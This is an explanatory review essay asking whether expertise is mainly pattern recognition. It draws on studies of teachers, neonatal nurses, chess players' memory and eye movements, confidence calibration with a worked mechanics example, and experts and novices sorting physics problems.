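# Is expertise mainly a matter of seeing patterns? The evidence, and what it means for judging AI systems

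## The claim and how it can be tested

Expertise is the capacity to perform unusually well in some domain, such as chess, medicine or teaching. Psychologists usually study it by giving experts and novices the same material and comparing how they interpret it. The US National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000) describes a typical example, a 1991 study by Sabers and colleagues. They showed expert and novice teachers a videotaped lesson on three screens, showing the left, centre and right of the classroom, and asked them to talk aloud about what they saw. One expert, who had heard no bell, saw that the pupils were already at their desks and busy, and concluded that this must be an accelerated group. Another inferred from the note-taking on the left-hand screen that the pupils had seen this kind of sheet before. A novice said, "They're getting ready for class, but I can't tell what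 they're doing."

Both groups looked at the same pictures. One explanation for the difference is that experience had changed what the experts saw. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who studied chess masters, wrote that with growing experience "abstraction is replaced by perception," meaning that a master sees what a beginner has to work out. The other explanation is that the experts knew a great deal about classrooms and applied that knowledge quickly. The transcripts fit either explanation. "They must be an accelerated group" sounds like something seen at a glance, but the teacher also justified it with general knowledge about how such groups behave.

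The claim that expertise is mainly a matter of seeing patterns usually combines three claims. The first is that experts perceive different patterns from novices, picking out different features and grouping them differently. The second is that experts have richer mental models, which are internal accounts of how a system works that people use to explain and predict what it does. The third is that experts' confidence is better calibrated, meaning that it more closely matches how often they are right. Any one of these can be true when the others are false. For example, a mechanic may hear a misfire at once with only a crude idea of its cause, while an engineer who can explain the engine perfectly may not notice the sound. Either of them may be too sure of the diagnosis.

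The answer affects how people who must judge AI systems could get better at it. If skill consists mostly of seeing patterns, they need practice on many cases with known outcomes; if it consists mostly of knowledge that someone can write down, a good manual could teach them much of it. Anyone who relies on their verdicts also needs to know whether their confidence is a sign of accuracy.

### The basic terms

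Declarative knowledge consists of the facts and rules a person can state, such as the name of a chess opening or the cause of a disease. Having more of it does not always make someone a better expert. In a 1991 study by Wineburg, also reported by the National Research Council, historians and gifted high-school seniors took a test of facts about the American Revolution. Historians of America knew most of the answers, but many of the other historians knew only a third, and several students outscored several historians. Both groups then read historical documents. The historians did far better than the students at proposing alternative explanations and checking sources against each other, whether they specialized in America, Asia or the Middle Ages.

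That result counts against the crude view that expertise is a large stock of facts. It gives much less support to the idea that experts see differently, because the historians knew how to handle evidence, and weighing one document against another is slow, deliberate work. The serious alternative to the pattern view is therefore that expertise is organised knowledge, meaning facts tied to general principles, causes and the conditions under which they apply.

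Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but cannot readily put into words, though careful questioning can sometimes draw it out. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not describe how. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter questioned them closely about particular incidents and identified a range of cues, which are observable features that carry information about something not directly observed. Some of the cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall and another colleague, Gamblian, then confirmed the findings with nurses at a second hospital and used them to build a course for new nurses. Since the nurses' tacit knowledge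 could be put into words and taught, an expert's inability to explain a judgment is weak evidence that no explanation exists.

Perceptual learning is a lasting change, through experience, in what a person can pick out or tell apart. Jenkin (2023) introduces it in *Perceptual Learning* with the example of an X-ray in which a radiologist sees a lesion and the patient sees a muddle of grey and white. Following the psychologist Robert Goldstone, Jenkin distinguishes four forms. People may learn to perceive fine differences they used to miss, or to perceive several things as one unit. They may also develop specialised perceptual detectors for things they meet often, such as particular faces, or learn where to direct their attention.

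The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Learning* (2017) excludes changes in perception that don't come from learning, such as the lasting effects of cataract surgery. It also excludes merely gaining a belief, as when a listener finds out that a symphony movement is a scherzo but the music sounds the same as before. Experiments can't easily separate a change in perception from a change in belief. Researchers commonly measure perceptual learning by better performance on perceptual tasks, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Perceptual Learning* notes, and a person's score can rise because the person sees more or because the person interprets the same sight better. Studies in the 1990s found that learning changes the primary sensory areas of adult brains much more than researchers had thought, which is some evidence that at least part of the improvement is perceptual.

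An intuition is a judgment that comes to mind without deliberate reasoning or awareness of what prompted it. Kahneman and Klein adopt Herbert Simon's account of skilled intuition, in which a cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information supplies the answer. Simon called intuition "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". Pattern theorists often cite this line, but in Simon's account recognition only gives access to the stored information, which may well include facts.

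### Why patterns and facts overlap

In the psychology of expertise, a chunk is a familiar group of elements that a person stores and recognises as one unit. Chunks can depend on causal knowledge as well as visual patterns. For example, electronics technicians could reproduce large parts of a complex circuit diagram after seeing it for a few seconds, and novices could not. The National Research Council explains that the technicians grouped the resistors and other parts that worked together as an amplifier, and could put each part back in place because they knew how a typical amplifier is built. Jenkin makes a similar point about chess, where players' knowledge of rules and strategy helps determine which groups of pieces they come to see as units.

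A fact can also tell a person where to look. Expert soccer players defending against an opponent watch the opponent's hips for longer than non-experts do, because the hips reveal the next move. A coach can explain this to a beginner in one sentence, but the beginner will still lack the experts' habit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats that habit as perceptual learning, since practice has made the experts' attention automatic and hard to control at will.

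Some philosophers think perceptual learning serves to move work from thought to perception, which frees thought for other tasks. The same entry attributes this view to Kevin Connolly. People learning a second language begin by recalling definitions and grammar rules. Once fluent, they hear the meaning of a sentence without doing this and can use the time to compose a reply. Critics point out that infants and animals learn perceptually too. Where the view does hold, testing people only once they are experts cannot reveal how their skill arose, because what they now recognize as a pattern may have started as a textbook rule.

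Chudnoff (2019), in *Two Kinds of Cognitive Expertise*, separates sensory from intellectual impressions. Expert birdwatchers identify a robin as a robin at least as fast as they identify it as a bird, whereas novices are slower to identify it as a robin than as a bird. The experts' impression is sensory because the pattern is in what they see. Grasping the pattern in the series 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 involves an intellectual impression, because the reader has to see the numerals but the pattern is in the numbers they represent. Chudnoff also counts an experienced nurse's immediate diagnosis as an intellectual impression.

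The pattern claim has a narrow version, about what experts see and hear, and a broad one, about quick recognition of any kind, however abstract. The broad version is much easier to confirm. It also conflicts less with the knowledge view, because recognising an abstract pattern requires the concepts that define it. Even X-ray reading, the standard example of a visual skill, may not fit the narrow version. *Phenomenological analysis of diagnostic radiology* argues that diagnosis depends on knowledge of anatomy, diseases and the imaging method, as well as on matching findings to remembered images.

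### What each side predicts

Although the two views overlap, they lead to different predictions. If expertise is mainly a matter of seeing patterns, experts should lose most of their advantage when familiar elements are scrambled, as chess masters do when recalling randomly placed pieces. They should keep their advantage when they see normal material too briefly to reason about it. Novices should gain little from an explanation and a lot from practice on many examples.

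If expertise depends mainly on knowledge that experts can state, a written test of that knowledge should predict who performs well, and a short explanation should help novices greatly. Sexing day-old chicks is a natural test case because it has long been a favourite example of a skill that can't be put into words.

None of these tests is decisive alone. Scrambling a chess position destroys the familiar groupings, but it also prevents players from applying their knowledge of strategy. Limiting viewing time provides better evidence because it rules out long chains of reasoning. However, it does not rule out recall of facts, since experts also retrieve what they know with little effort, and an observer could mistake a fact recalled in half a second for perception.

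Written tests have a different weakness. *How Experts Differ from Novices*, a chapter of *How People Learn*, says that many of them measure factual knowledge but not whether students know when, where and why to use it. A low correlation between test scores and skill may therefore mean only that the test was poor. A high correlation is also ambiguous, because years of practice tend to teach people both facts and patterns, whichever of the two produces the skill.

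Experiments that train novices avoid this last problem because the researcher decides who receives an explanation and who receives examples. They come closest to a fair test of the two views, but their results still need careful interpretation. An explanation may fail because it described the wrong cue, and if it succeeds, someone may first have had to draw the cue out of experts who could not state it, as happened with the nurses.

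Testing for mental models requires a different approach, using cases that are new in some important way. If the system changes, someone who understands how it works should be able to work out at least some of the consequences, while someone who only recognises familiar situations should do badly.

### Measuring confidence

The claim about confidence needs its own measures. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, call a forecast calibrated if events given a probability of, say, 70% happen 70% of the time. They separate this from discrimination, the ability to tell likelier cases from less likely ones. The hit rate (the share of real cases that a judge flags) and the false-alarm rate (the share of other cases that the judge flags) describe discrimination.

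Suppose three mechanics inspect the same 100 used cars, 40 of which have a hidden engine fault. The base rate, or the share of cars with the fault, is 40%.

Ann knows only the base rate, so she gives every car a 40% chance of a fault. Ben gives 50 of the cars a 70% chance each, and 35 of them turn out to be faulty. He gives the other 50 a 10% chance each, and 5 of them turn out to be faulty. Carla divides the cars as Ben does, but gives each car in the first group a 100% chance and each car in the second a 0% chance. Ben and Carla both flag the cars in the first group.

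| Mechanic | Stated chance of a fault | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 40% for every car | 0% or 100% | 0% or 100% | Yes | 0.24 |
| Ben | 70% or 10% | 87.5% (35 of 40) | 25% (15 of 60) | Yes | 0.15 |
| Carla | 100% or 0% | 87.5% (35 of 40) | 25% (15 of 60) | No | 0.20 |

Ann is perfectly calibrated, but her numbers are no use to a buyer. Because they are all the same, any cut-off flags either every car or none, so her two rates rise and fall together. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, notes that an event's overall frequency is always a reliable forecast of it but not a very informative one. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, call a forecaster like Ann a "base rate judge" and use such a judge's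 score as the baseline that others have to beat.

Carla has the opposite trouble. She tells the cars apart as well as Ben does, and hit and false-alarm rates alone would never expose her overconfidence. The Brier score does. It takes the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a fault, 0 for none), squares it and averages over all the cars, so lower is better. Dimitriadis and colleagues break such a score into three parts:

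score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty here depends only on the base rate, and is 0.24 for all three mechanics. Ann shows no discrimination and no miscalibration, so her score is also 0.24. Ben's discrimination lowers his score by 0.09, to 0.15. Carla's discrimination lowers hers by the same amount, but her miscalibration adds 0.05, which brings it to 0.20.

People who are good at recognizing patterns can still misjudge how confident to be. One psychological reason, Kahneman and Klein point out, is that people's confidence often reflects how consistent their information is, whatever its quality, so weak, repetitive evidence can leave them very sure.

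Calibration can also fail when the judge is as good as ever at telling cases apart. Suppose Ben moves to a dealer where only 40 cars in 1,000 have the fault, and faulty and sound cars look just as they did before. He still catches 35 of the 40, but he also flags a quarter of the 960 sound cars, which is 240. Only about 13% of the 275 cars he flags are faulty. If he still gives each flagged car a 70% chance of being faulty, he is badly overconfident. More practice at spotting the fault would not by itself correct this. He would have to learn how rare the fault is at the new dealer.

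## Chess studies: memory, eye movements and tests of knowledge

Chess became the main testing ground for the pattern view partly because it has an unusually good, fine-grained measure of skill. Tournament players have an Elo rating, a number that goes up when they win and down when they lose. *Expertise in Chess* (Gobet and Charness, 2006) puts masters at about 2200 points, grandmasters at about 2500 and the world's best players above 2800. In the American system, "experts" come just below masters, and class A players just below experts. Researchers can therefore check how closely any ability, such as memory for positions, correlates with playing strength.

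### De Groot's two findings

In the 1940s de Groot asked strong players to think aloud while they chose a move in an unfamiliar position. Five grandmasters and five experts looked similarly far ahead, considered similar numbers of positions and proposed similar numbers of candidate moves. Hardly anyone looked at more than a hundred positions before deciding. The grandmasters still chose better moves, and chose them faster, because they tended to spend their time on relevant moves.

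A memory task separated the players much more sharply. De Groot showed them a position from a master game for between 2 and 15 seconds, then asked them to rebuild it from memory on another board. Gobet reports in *Expert Memory* (1998) that the grandmaster placed 93% of the pieces correctly on average after seeing the board for 2 to 5 seconds. The weakest player, roughly of class A strength, barely reached 50%. De Groot concluded that grandmasters find better moves because of what they know and how they organise what they see, rather than because they search differently.

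### Real boards and random boards

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon wanted to identify the units that a master sees. They gave two tasks to a master, a class A player and a novice. In one task, the player copied a position that stayed in view onto a second board, glancing back and forth between the two. The other repeated de Groot's memory task with a viewing time of five seconds.

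Chase and Simon assumed that pieces placed after a single glance, or in quick succession, came from the same chunk, and that a new glance or a long pause marked the start of another. After comparing the two tasks, they adopted the working rule that pieces probably belonged to the same chunk if a player placed them within two seconds of each other and they had several things in common, such as colour or a relation of attack or defence.

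The master recalled more and larger chunks than the weaker players on positions from real games, but did little or no better than them when Chase and Simon arranged the pieces at random. A photographic memory would have worked on both kinds of board. Michelene Chi made a similar point in 1978 by comparing children who played chess with adults who did not. The children remembered more of the chess positions, even though the adults remembered more digits.

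The study had only three players, and the master was not playing much chess at the time. But the expert advantage on meaningful material is well established, because other researchers have found it repeatedly. Gobet lists Go, bridge, music, electronics, programming and basketball among the fields where it appears.

Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, corrected the finding about random boards by showing that stronger players recall random positions slightly better than weaker players. Most earlier studies had found the same tendency but had too few participants to establish it. The advantage appears whether players see the board for one second or for sixty.

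Chunks can explain this small advantage. A player who knows tens of thousands of patterns will sometimes find one on a random board by chance, and computer simulations of chunking produced the same effect. However, *Visuo-spatial Working Memory in Chess Experts* (2022) raises the possibility of a "somewhat generalized expertise effect", meaning that experts may handle chess boards better even without familiar patterns. Any such effect probably does not extend far beyond chess. Schneider and colleagues found that experts' lead was largest on meaningful positions, smaller on random ones and almost absent on a board task unrelated to chess.

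### How 25 pieces fit into six chunks

Boards in these experiments hold about 25 pieces, the average across the 13 experiments that Macmillan's *Chess memory* combines in one graph. In Chase and Simon's theory, short-term memory holds only about seven items. The invented position below shows how a master could stay within that limit.

| Group | Pieces |
|---|---|
| White's castled king and rook, the bishop in front of the king, and three pawns | 6 |
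| Black's castled king and rook, a knight guarding them, and three pawns | 6 |
| Two white and two black pawns facing each other in the centre | 4 |
| White's queen and other rook, lined up against a black rook on an open file | 3 |
| Black's queen and bishop on one diagonal, and a pawn that the queen protects | 3 |
| White's knight, the pawn that protects it, and the pawn next to that one | 3 |
| **Total** | **25** |

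The first group comes from the Chess Programming Wiki, which notes that even a mediocre player could remember it as a unit, while a beginner would have to remember six separate pieces. A beginner who can hold seven items in memory would remember about seven of the 25 pieces, or 28%. Someone who saw the pieces in pairs could remember 14, or 56%, close to the score of de Groot's weakest player. The master needs only six items for the whole board. Scrambling the pieces breaks up most of the groups, so the master has to remember pieces one at a time like everyone else.

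### From a familiar pattern to a move

Chase and Simon also had to explain how chunks lead to good moves, since remembering a board is different from playing well on it. Their explanation, chunking theory, relies on a discrimination net, a branching series of tests rather like the game of twenty questions.

Suppose a player looks at the corner where White has castled. The first test might be whether the king stands one square in from the corner, the next whether a bishop is directly in front of the king, and the next whether a pawn is in front of the bishop. Each answer determines the next test. The last answer leads to a stored chunk, the whole six-piece formation, and the player holds a pointer to it in short-term memory.

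The chunk can then trigger a "production", a rule that links a condition to an action. For example, a player who recognises the same formation with the bishop missing may think of bringing the queen towards the squares the bishop used to guard. The player can examine that move further or reject it.

Gobet reports the theory's estimates that each test takes about 10 milliseconds and learning a new chunk takes about eight seconds. If every test had two possible answers, 16 tests could pick out one pattern among 65,536 in about a sixth of a second. A person could therefore store a very large number of patterns and still recognize one very quickly.

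This is the mechanism behind Simon's definition of intuition as recognition. The pattern on the board is the cue, and the production, an if-then rule, supplies the move. The rule may be as simple as "If the bishop in front of the king has gone, attack the squares it guarded", which a coach could tell a beginner. Gary Klein's model of recognition-primed decisions later applied a similar idea to professionals such as firefighters.

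#### How many patterns a master knows

Researchers have only estimated how many chunks a master knows. The best-known estimates come from MAPP, a computer program that Simon and Kevin Gilmartin wrote to imitate players in the memory task. The program recalled positions better than class A players but worse than masters. Simon and Gilmartin extrapolated from its results and estimated that a master needs between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns. Writers often quote 50,000, which is roughly the number of words that a competent English speaker knows.

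The psychologist Dennis Holding objected that players would need far fewer chunks if one chunk could represent the same group of pieces anywhere on the board. Pertti Saariluoma tested this by swapping quarters of a position, and Gobet and Simon tested it by showing players mirror images of positions. Players recalled less in both cases, which suggests that they store a pattern together with its location. Later simulations with another program, CHREST, put the number of chunks needed for grandmaster level at 300,000 or more. That is three to thirty times the earlier estimate, which shows how much these estimates depend on the details of the program.

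Storing the patterns seems to account for little of the time it takes to become a master. Storing 50,000 chunks at eight seconds each would take only about 111 hours. Yet Gobet and Charness say that few players reach master level with less than 1,000 hours of serious study, and Simon and Chase thought it took at least ten years. Gobet explains the difference by arguing that players must also learn productions, larger structures and the links between all of these. If he is right, a large part of becoming a master is learning what the patterns mean.

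#### Template theory

Several experiments challenged chunking theory's account of short-term memory. If players hold only a few pointers there, any distraction should erase them. In 1976, Neil Charness made players wait 30 seconds before rebuilding a position and gave some of them another task in the meantime. Their recall fell by only 6 to 8%, and even looking for the best move in a different position did no significant harm. Other researchers showed players several boards in succession, and one person whom Gobet and Simon had trained in a memory technique correctly replaced up to 160 pieces from nine boards.

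Gobet and Simon responded with template theory. A template is a large chunk that a player develops through long experience with one type of position, such as those that arise from a favourite opening. It has a fixed core and slots for details that vary, including the squares of particular pieces, possible moves and suitable plans. A player can fill a slot in about a second, much less time than it takes to learn a new chunk. One template can therefore represent most of a board, and a player needs to hold only a few templates in memory to remember several boards.

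CHREST, a computer model, implements parts of this theory. It learns chunks and templates by scanning positions from masters' games, and it has reproduced many details of human recall and eye movements. That makes the mechanism credible, although a different one might produce the same behaviour.

Template theory is also a step towards the knowledge view. Seeing the board is the main way to reach a template, but a player can also reach one through the name of an opening or a description of its strategy. Players can put into words much of what the slots contain, such as plans and strategic features.

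### What players take in at a glance

When players see a position only briefly, they have little time to reason about it. In 1973 S. H. Ellis showed players common patterns of eight white pieces on small boards for 150 milliseconds. Class A players remembered 6.7 of the eight pieces on average, and players of class D and below remembered 4.5. In a later experiment by Gobet and Simon, masters saw full positions of 26 pieces for one second and placed about 70% of the pieces correctly. When they saw the positions for two seconds, they placed nearly 90% correctly.

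Recall tests still measure memory as well as perception. In *Visual Span in Expert Chess Players*, Reingold, Charness and colleagues (2001) studied perception more directly by measuring how much of the board a player takes in during one fixation, the short rest between eye movements. They alternated two versions of a board, with a brief blank between them, and asked the player to find the one piece that differed. People are surprisingly bad at noticing such changes.

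While the player searched, an eye tracker followed their gaze, and the computer turned every piece outside a circular window centred on that gaze into a grey blob. The researchers adjusted the window to find the smallest size that did not slow the player down, which they took as the player's visual span.

Sixteen novices, eight intermediate players and eight experts took part. On positions from real games, the experts had a far larger span than the other two groups and found the changing piece faster. On random boards, their span was no larger than the other groups'. The random boards had pieces on the same squares as the real ones and differed only in which piece stood where, so which squares were occupied cannot explain the result. Reasoning about moves is also an unlikely explanation, because finding a changed piece requires no knowledge of chess. This is the strongest evidence from the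 chess studies for the narrow claim that experts see differently.

Reingold and colleagues gave 40 other people a simple chess problem. Each three-by-three board showed a king and one or two enemy pieces, and participants had to decide whether the king was in check. Experts took 0.86 seconds on average and novices 1.21. Experts answered without moving their eyes from the empty central square in 15.9% of trials, compared with 2.6% for intermediate players and 1.6% for novices. When experts did move their eyes, they made fewer fixations, and a larger share of these fell between pieces. This suggests that experts took in the relation between two pieces at once, while novices looked at each piece in turn.

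The researchers also replaced the usual chess symbols with letters. A rook attacks along the same lines however it is drawn, so an advantage based only on knowing the rules should have stayed the same. With letters, experts made more fixations and looked directly at the pieces more often, while novices showed neither change. The evidence from speed and accuracy was weaker, since the switch to letters did not slow experts or increase their errors significantly more than it did for novices.

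A later experiment found a clearer effect on speed. Reingold and Sheridan (2023), in *Chess Expertise Reflects Domain-specific Perceptual Processing*, asked 18 experts and 24 novices to search six small boards for the one where two pieces attacked the king at once. The experts were much faster than the novices with the usual piece symbols, but their lead shrank substantially when letters replaced the symbols. Part of the skill evidently depends on how the pieces look, and the part that remains with letters may be more abstract.

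Deciding whether a king is in check is very different from choosing a good move. Charness, Reingold and colleagues connected the two tasks by recording players' eye movements while they chose a move on a full board. In the first five fixations, which took little more than a second, experts looked more often than intermediate players at squares that a strong international master had rated as relevant. They then chose better moves, and did so faster.

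### What players know and can say

In *Role of Verbal Knowledge in Chess Skill* (1988), Pfau and Murphy tested 59 rated players and found that their ratings were highly related to the chess knowledge they could state, but only moderately related to their memory for positions. If chess skill were mainly a matter of seeing patterns, memory for positions should have been the better guide to playing strength. The result is a problem for the pattern view because de Groot, and later Chase and Simon, relied so heavily on memory for positions.

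However, players who score well on a knowledge test have probably also seen many patterns. A memory test that uses only a few boards may be unreliable, and scores on an unreliable test will correlate weakly with rating even if the ability it measures matters a great deal.

In *Chess knowledge predicts chess memory even after controlling for chess experience*, Lane and Chang (2018) investigated what explains memory for chess positions. They tested 79 players on memory, declarative chess knowledge and fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. They also asked how long the players had studied chess and played it outside tournaments, and looked up their tournament games in databases.

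Chess knowledge correlated .67 with memory for positions, so the two shared about 45% of their variation. Part of this overlap exists because people who have played more both know more and remember more. After Lane and Chang controlled for experience, knowledge still explained 16% of the variation in memory, and fluid intelligence explained another 13%. Among players who have spent equal time on chess, those who can state more about the game therefore tend to remember positions better. This is hard to explain if recall depends only on familiar patterns.

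However, time spent on chess is only a rough guide to how many patterns someone has learned. A more attentive player may learn more patterns and more facts in the same number of hours, and the knowledge score would then partly reflect how many patterns the player has learned. Lane and Chang conclude that conceptual knowledge and recognition of familiar patterns both play important roles.

#### What chunks contain

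Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015) examined the chunks themselves in *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*. They compared 25 rated players with 25 people who could not correctly say how a knight or a pawn moves. They showed each position several times, for five seconds each time, and counted pieces as a chunk if the person recalled them one right after another on the first two attempts.

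People who knew nothing about chess also recalled pieces in chunks, though smaller ones. Their largest chunk in a real position averaged 2.6 pieces, against 4.6 for the players. Neighbouring pieces within a chunk had about as many things in common for non-players as for players, because anyone can group pieces that are the same colour, the same type or close together. But the players' chunks contained about twice as many relations of attack and defence, which supports Jenkin's point that knowing the rules helps shape what players see as a unit.

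Among the rated players, the size of the largest chunk correlated .60 with rating after allowing for age, but the number of attack and defence relations did not correlate significantly with rating. This makes sense if every rated player knows the rules well enough to see an attack, and stronger players can combine more into one unit. The measurements were not very stable, though. Among rated players, the size of the largest chunk on one board correlated only .29 with its size on another, and 25 players are too few to rule out modest effects of other kinds.

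#### Recall among beginners

Memory for positions also seems to matter for novices. Petrova (2026), in *The cognitive difference between amateur and expert chess players*, describes a study by Isidoro Astudillo-Sandoval and colleagues, *Cognitive foundations of chess performance in novice players*. They tested 51 university students with six months to two years of basic training. The students saw 40 positions for five seconds each, half from real games and half random, and rebuilt each one on an electronic board. They also took tests of working memory, planning, mental flexibility and mental rotation.

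Recall of real positions was the best single predictor of skill and explained 35% of the differences in estimated rating. Working memory was related to rating on its own, but added nothing significant once the researchers included recall. The students had no official ratings, so the researchers estimated them from a test of ten chess puzzles. A more important limitation is that the study compared recall with general mental abilities, not with knowledge of chess. The result is therefore good evidence that something specific to chess matters even for beginners, but it doesn't show whether that is patterns or facts.

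### Recognition against search

In Chase and Simon's account, masters search as well as recognise patterns. A master imagines a move, recognises new patterns in the resulting position, and gets further candidate moves from those patterns. The dispute is over how much of the difference between strong and weak players comes from recognising patterns and how much from looking ahead.

Holding gave search a much larger role. According to his SEEK theory (search, evaluation, knowledge), masters search more and better, judge the resulting positions more accurately and know more about the game. In this theory, they remember the gist of a position and do not need chunks. Holding also thought that players store most of the principles that guide their search as words. Gobet objects that nobody has tested SEEK systematically and that it is too vague to turn into a working program. Gobet helped invent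 template theory, so he is not a neutral judge, but his complaint about vagueness is serious because a theory that does not specify its mechanisms is hard to prove wrong.

Holding also argued that de Groot had tested too few players to detect differences in search. *Expertise-dependent perceptual performance in chess tasks with varying complexity* (2022) mentions similar criticism of the sample, the statistics and the choice of participants. Studies that included weaker players did find some differences. Charness suggested that search depth increases with skill up to expert level and then stays about the same. But Charness also followed one Canadian player for nine years and found no significant increase in depth, although the player's rating rose from 1600 to 2300. Saariluoma found that grandmasters and international masters sometimes search less deeply than masters do.

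#### Chess with less time to think

Fast games are a different test, since a player with little time cannot search much. Roberta Calderwood and colleagues found that masters could still make fairly good decisions with about five seconds per move. Gobet and Simon examined games in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played simultaneously against teams of up to eight grandmasters and international masters. He played less well than usual, but still well enough to rank among the top six or so players in the world.

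Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst compared how often top grandmasters blundered in standard games, with about three minutes per move, and in rapid games, with less than 30 seconds. The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in standard games and 6.85 in rapid games. Chabris and Hearst saw the increase as evidence that search matters. Gobet and Charness think it more natural to conclude that cutting thinking time to a sixth made little difference, which favours pattern recognition.

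The numbers give some support to both readings. The blunder rate rose by 36%, a large relative increase, but this amounts to one extra blunder in about 14 games of 38 moves. A single mistake can decide a game between top players, so even that may matter a good deal. The count also covers only the worst errors, and a player short of time may make many slightly inferior moves. The comparison shows that grandmasters can avoid most blunders with little time to search, but not how much strength they gain from the remaining two and a half minutes.

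#### Chess with unfamiliar positions

Holding and Reynolds tried to separate search from recognition by using positions with few familiar patterns. In 1982 they showed players semi-random positions for eight seconds, asked them to recall the positions, and then gave them a few minutes to choose a move. Stronger players chose better moves even though they remembered the positions no better than weaker players. They appeared to be using a skill that does not depend on recognising the position.

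Schultetus and Charness repeated the experiment in 1999 and added another memory test after the players had chosen their moves. This time the stronger players remembered the positions better. Schultetus and Charness argued that strong players had formed new patterns while they were thinking, so pattern recognition still underlies their skill. But the result fits Holding's view at least as well, because the patterns could be a product of good thinking rather than its source. The stronger players may have remembered more because they had analysed and understood the position, just as a reader remembers a difficult paragraph better after working out what it means.

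Familiar ideas can also mislead strong players. Saariluoma gave strong players tactical problems that had both a stereotyped solution and a shorter, less typical one. They tended to choose the stereotyped solution and miss the shorter one. Players who relied mainly on search should have found the shorter solution more often, so recognition evidently directs what strong players search for.

### What comparisons of experts and novices can show

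In most of these studies, researchers scrambled the pieces, replaced symbols with letters or limited the viewing time, and could be confident that these changes caused the drop in performance. But they could not randomly assign people to become masters. The studies therefore establish that experts' recall and visual span depend on familiar arrangements, but not that these patterns are why experts win games, since a good memory for positions could be a by-product of thousands of hours of practice.

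Masters also differ from novices in many other ways. Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016) combined earlier studies in *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* and found an average correlation of .24 between chess skill and measures of cognitive ability. The correlation with fluid reasoning was .32 among unranked players and .14 among ranked ones. Intelligence could help people learn both patterns and facts, particularly at the start, which could explain part of the correlation between chess skill and knowledge of either.

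The evidence on practice is even harder to interpret. Charness and colleagues surveyed tournament players and found that hours of serious study alone and the number of chess books they owned both predicted rating. A chess book contains verbal explanations and hundreds of positions, often on the same page. Someone who reads many of them will learn more of both, and no statistical control can cleanly separate the two.

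Comparing players with themselves removes some of these problems. Chassy and Gobet (2011), in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, describe an experiment in which Bilalić and colleagues gave players positions from openings they specialised in and openings they did not play. On unfamiliar openings, the players lost about one standard deviation of skill in both recall and problem solving, so a grandmaster would perform like a master. Each player's intelligence, years of practice and general search ability were the same in both conditions, so the difference must come mostly from experience with the particular opening, though that experience includes its typical patterns as well as its known moves and plans.

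By teaching novices, researchers can vary what people learn. André Didierjean and colleagues used worked examples to teach novices the smothered mate, in which a knight checkmates a king hemmed in by its own pieces. The novices could apply what they had learned to new problems that looked like the examples, but not to problems that required the abstract principle behind them. At that stage they had learned something closer to a pattern than a rule, but masters have had years of varied examples from which to work out the principle.

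## Sorting physics problems and reading medical images

The arrangement a chess master recognises is visible on the board. A textbook physics problem is a few lines of prose, so an expert's advantage with it can have little to do with eyesight. Medical images are more like the chessboard, and are probably the best place to look for experts who see more than other people do.

### How novices and experts sorted problems

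Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, gave 24 mechanics problems, each on its own card, to eight advanced physics doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. The problems came from eight chapters of a standard textbook. Everyone had to group the cards by how they would solve the problems, without pencil and paper so that nobody could work out the answers.

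Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average, but they sorted the problems differently. The undergraduates sorted by surface features, meaning the objects, terms and physical layout in a problem. All eight grouped two problems about rotating disks together, and seven grouped two problems about blocks on slopes. The doctoral students sorted by the physical principle that solves the problem, which Chi and colleagues call its deep structure. Six of them grouped one of those slope problems with a problem about a spring, because conservation of energy solves both. The two groups shared only five of the 20 distinct categories.

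The clearest example comes from a follow-up experiment that included two pulley problems differing only in their final question. In both, a man lowers himself from a height by holding a rope that runs over a frictionless pulley to a block lighter than he is. The solver must find the tension in the rope in one problem and the man's speed when he hits the ground in the other.

Suppose the man has a mass of 75 kg, the block has a mass of 50 kg, the drop is 4 metres, and gravity is rounded to 10 m/s². To find the tension, a physicist applies Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration. The man's weight exceeds the block's by 250 newtons, which accelerates the combined 125 kg at 2 m/s². To lift the block at that rate, the rope must pull on it with 50 × (10 + 2) = 600 newtons. To find the speed, the physicist only needs to compare the energy at the start and end. The man loses 3,000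 joules of potential energy and the block gains 2,000. The remaining 1,000 joules become the kinetic energy of the combined 125 kg, which gives a speed of 4 m/s.

Four people sorted the set that contained this pair:

| Sorter | Group for the tension problem | Group for the speed problem |
|---|---|---|
| Novice with one mechanics course | "Always a block of some mass hanging down" | The same group |
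| Fourth-year physics student | Force problems with a massless pulley | The same group |
| Graduate student | Statics or balanced forces | Conservation of energy |
| Professor | Newton's second law | Conservation of energy |

Each level had only one person, so the neat progression illustrates the idea more than it proves it. The professor had also spent a lot of time thinking about how to solve the problems before sorting them.

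### Principles that nobody can see

The doctoral students could see nothing on the cards that connects a spring to a slope. The two problems look alike only to someone who knows what energy is and when physicists treat it as conserved. The experts' categories are therefore based on theory, and the finding supports the claim about richer mental models much more than the claim about perception in the narrow sense.

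Other results from the same project support the same conclusion. When eight novices and eight graduate students circled the words that helped them judge how hard a problem was, their choices overlapped heavily, and the graduate students' words were nearly always a subset of the novices'. Both groups had noticed much the same things but interpreted them differently. When asked which features had suggested a method, two physicists mentioned things the text never stated, such as a "before and after" situation or the absence of outside forces. Two novices mentioned friction, gravity, pulleys and slopes.

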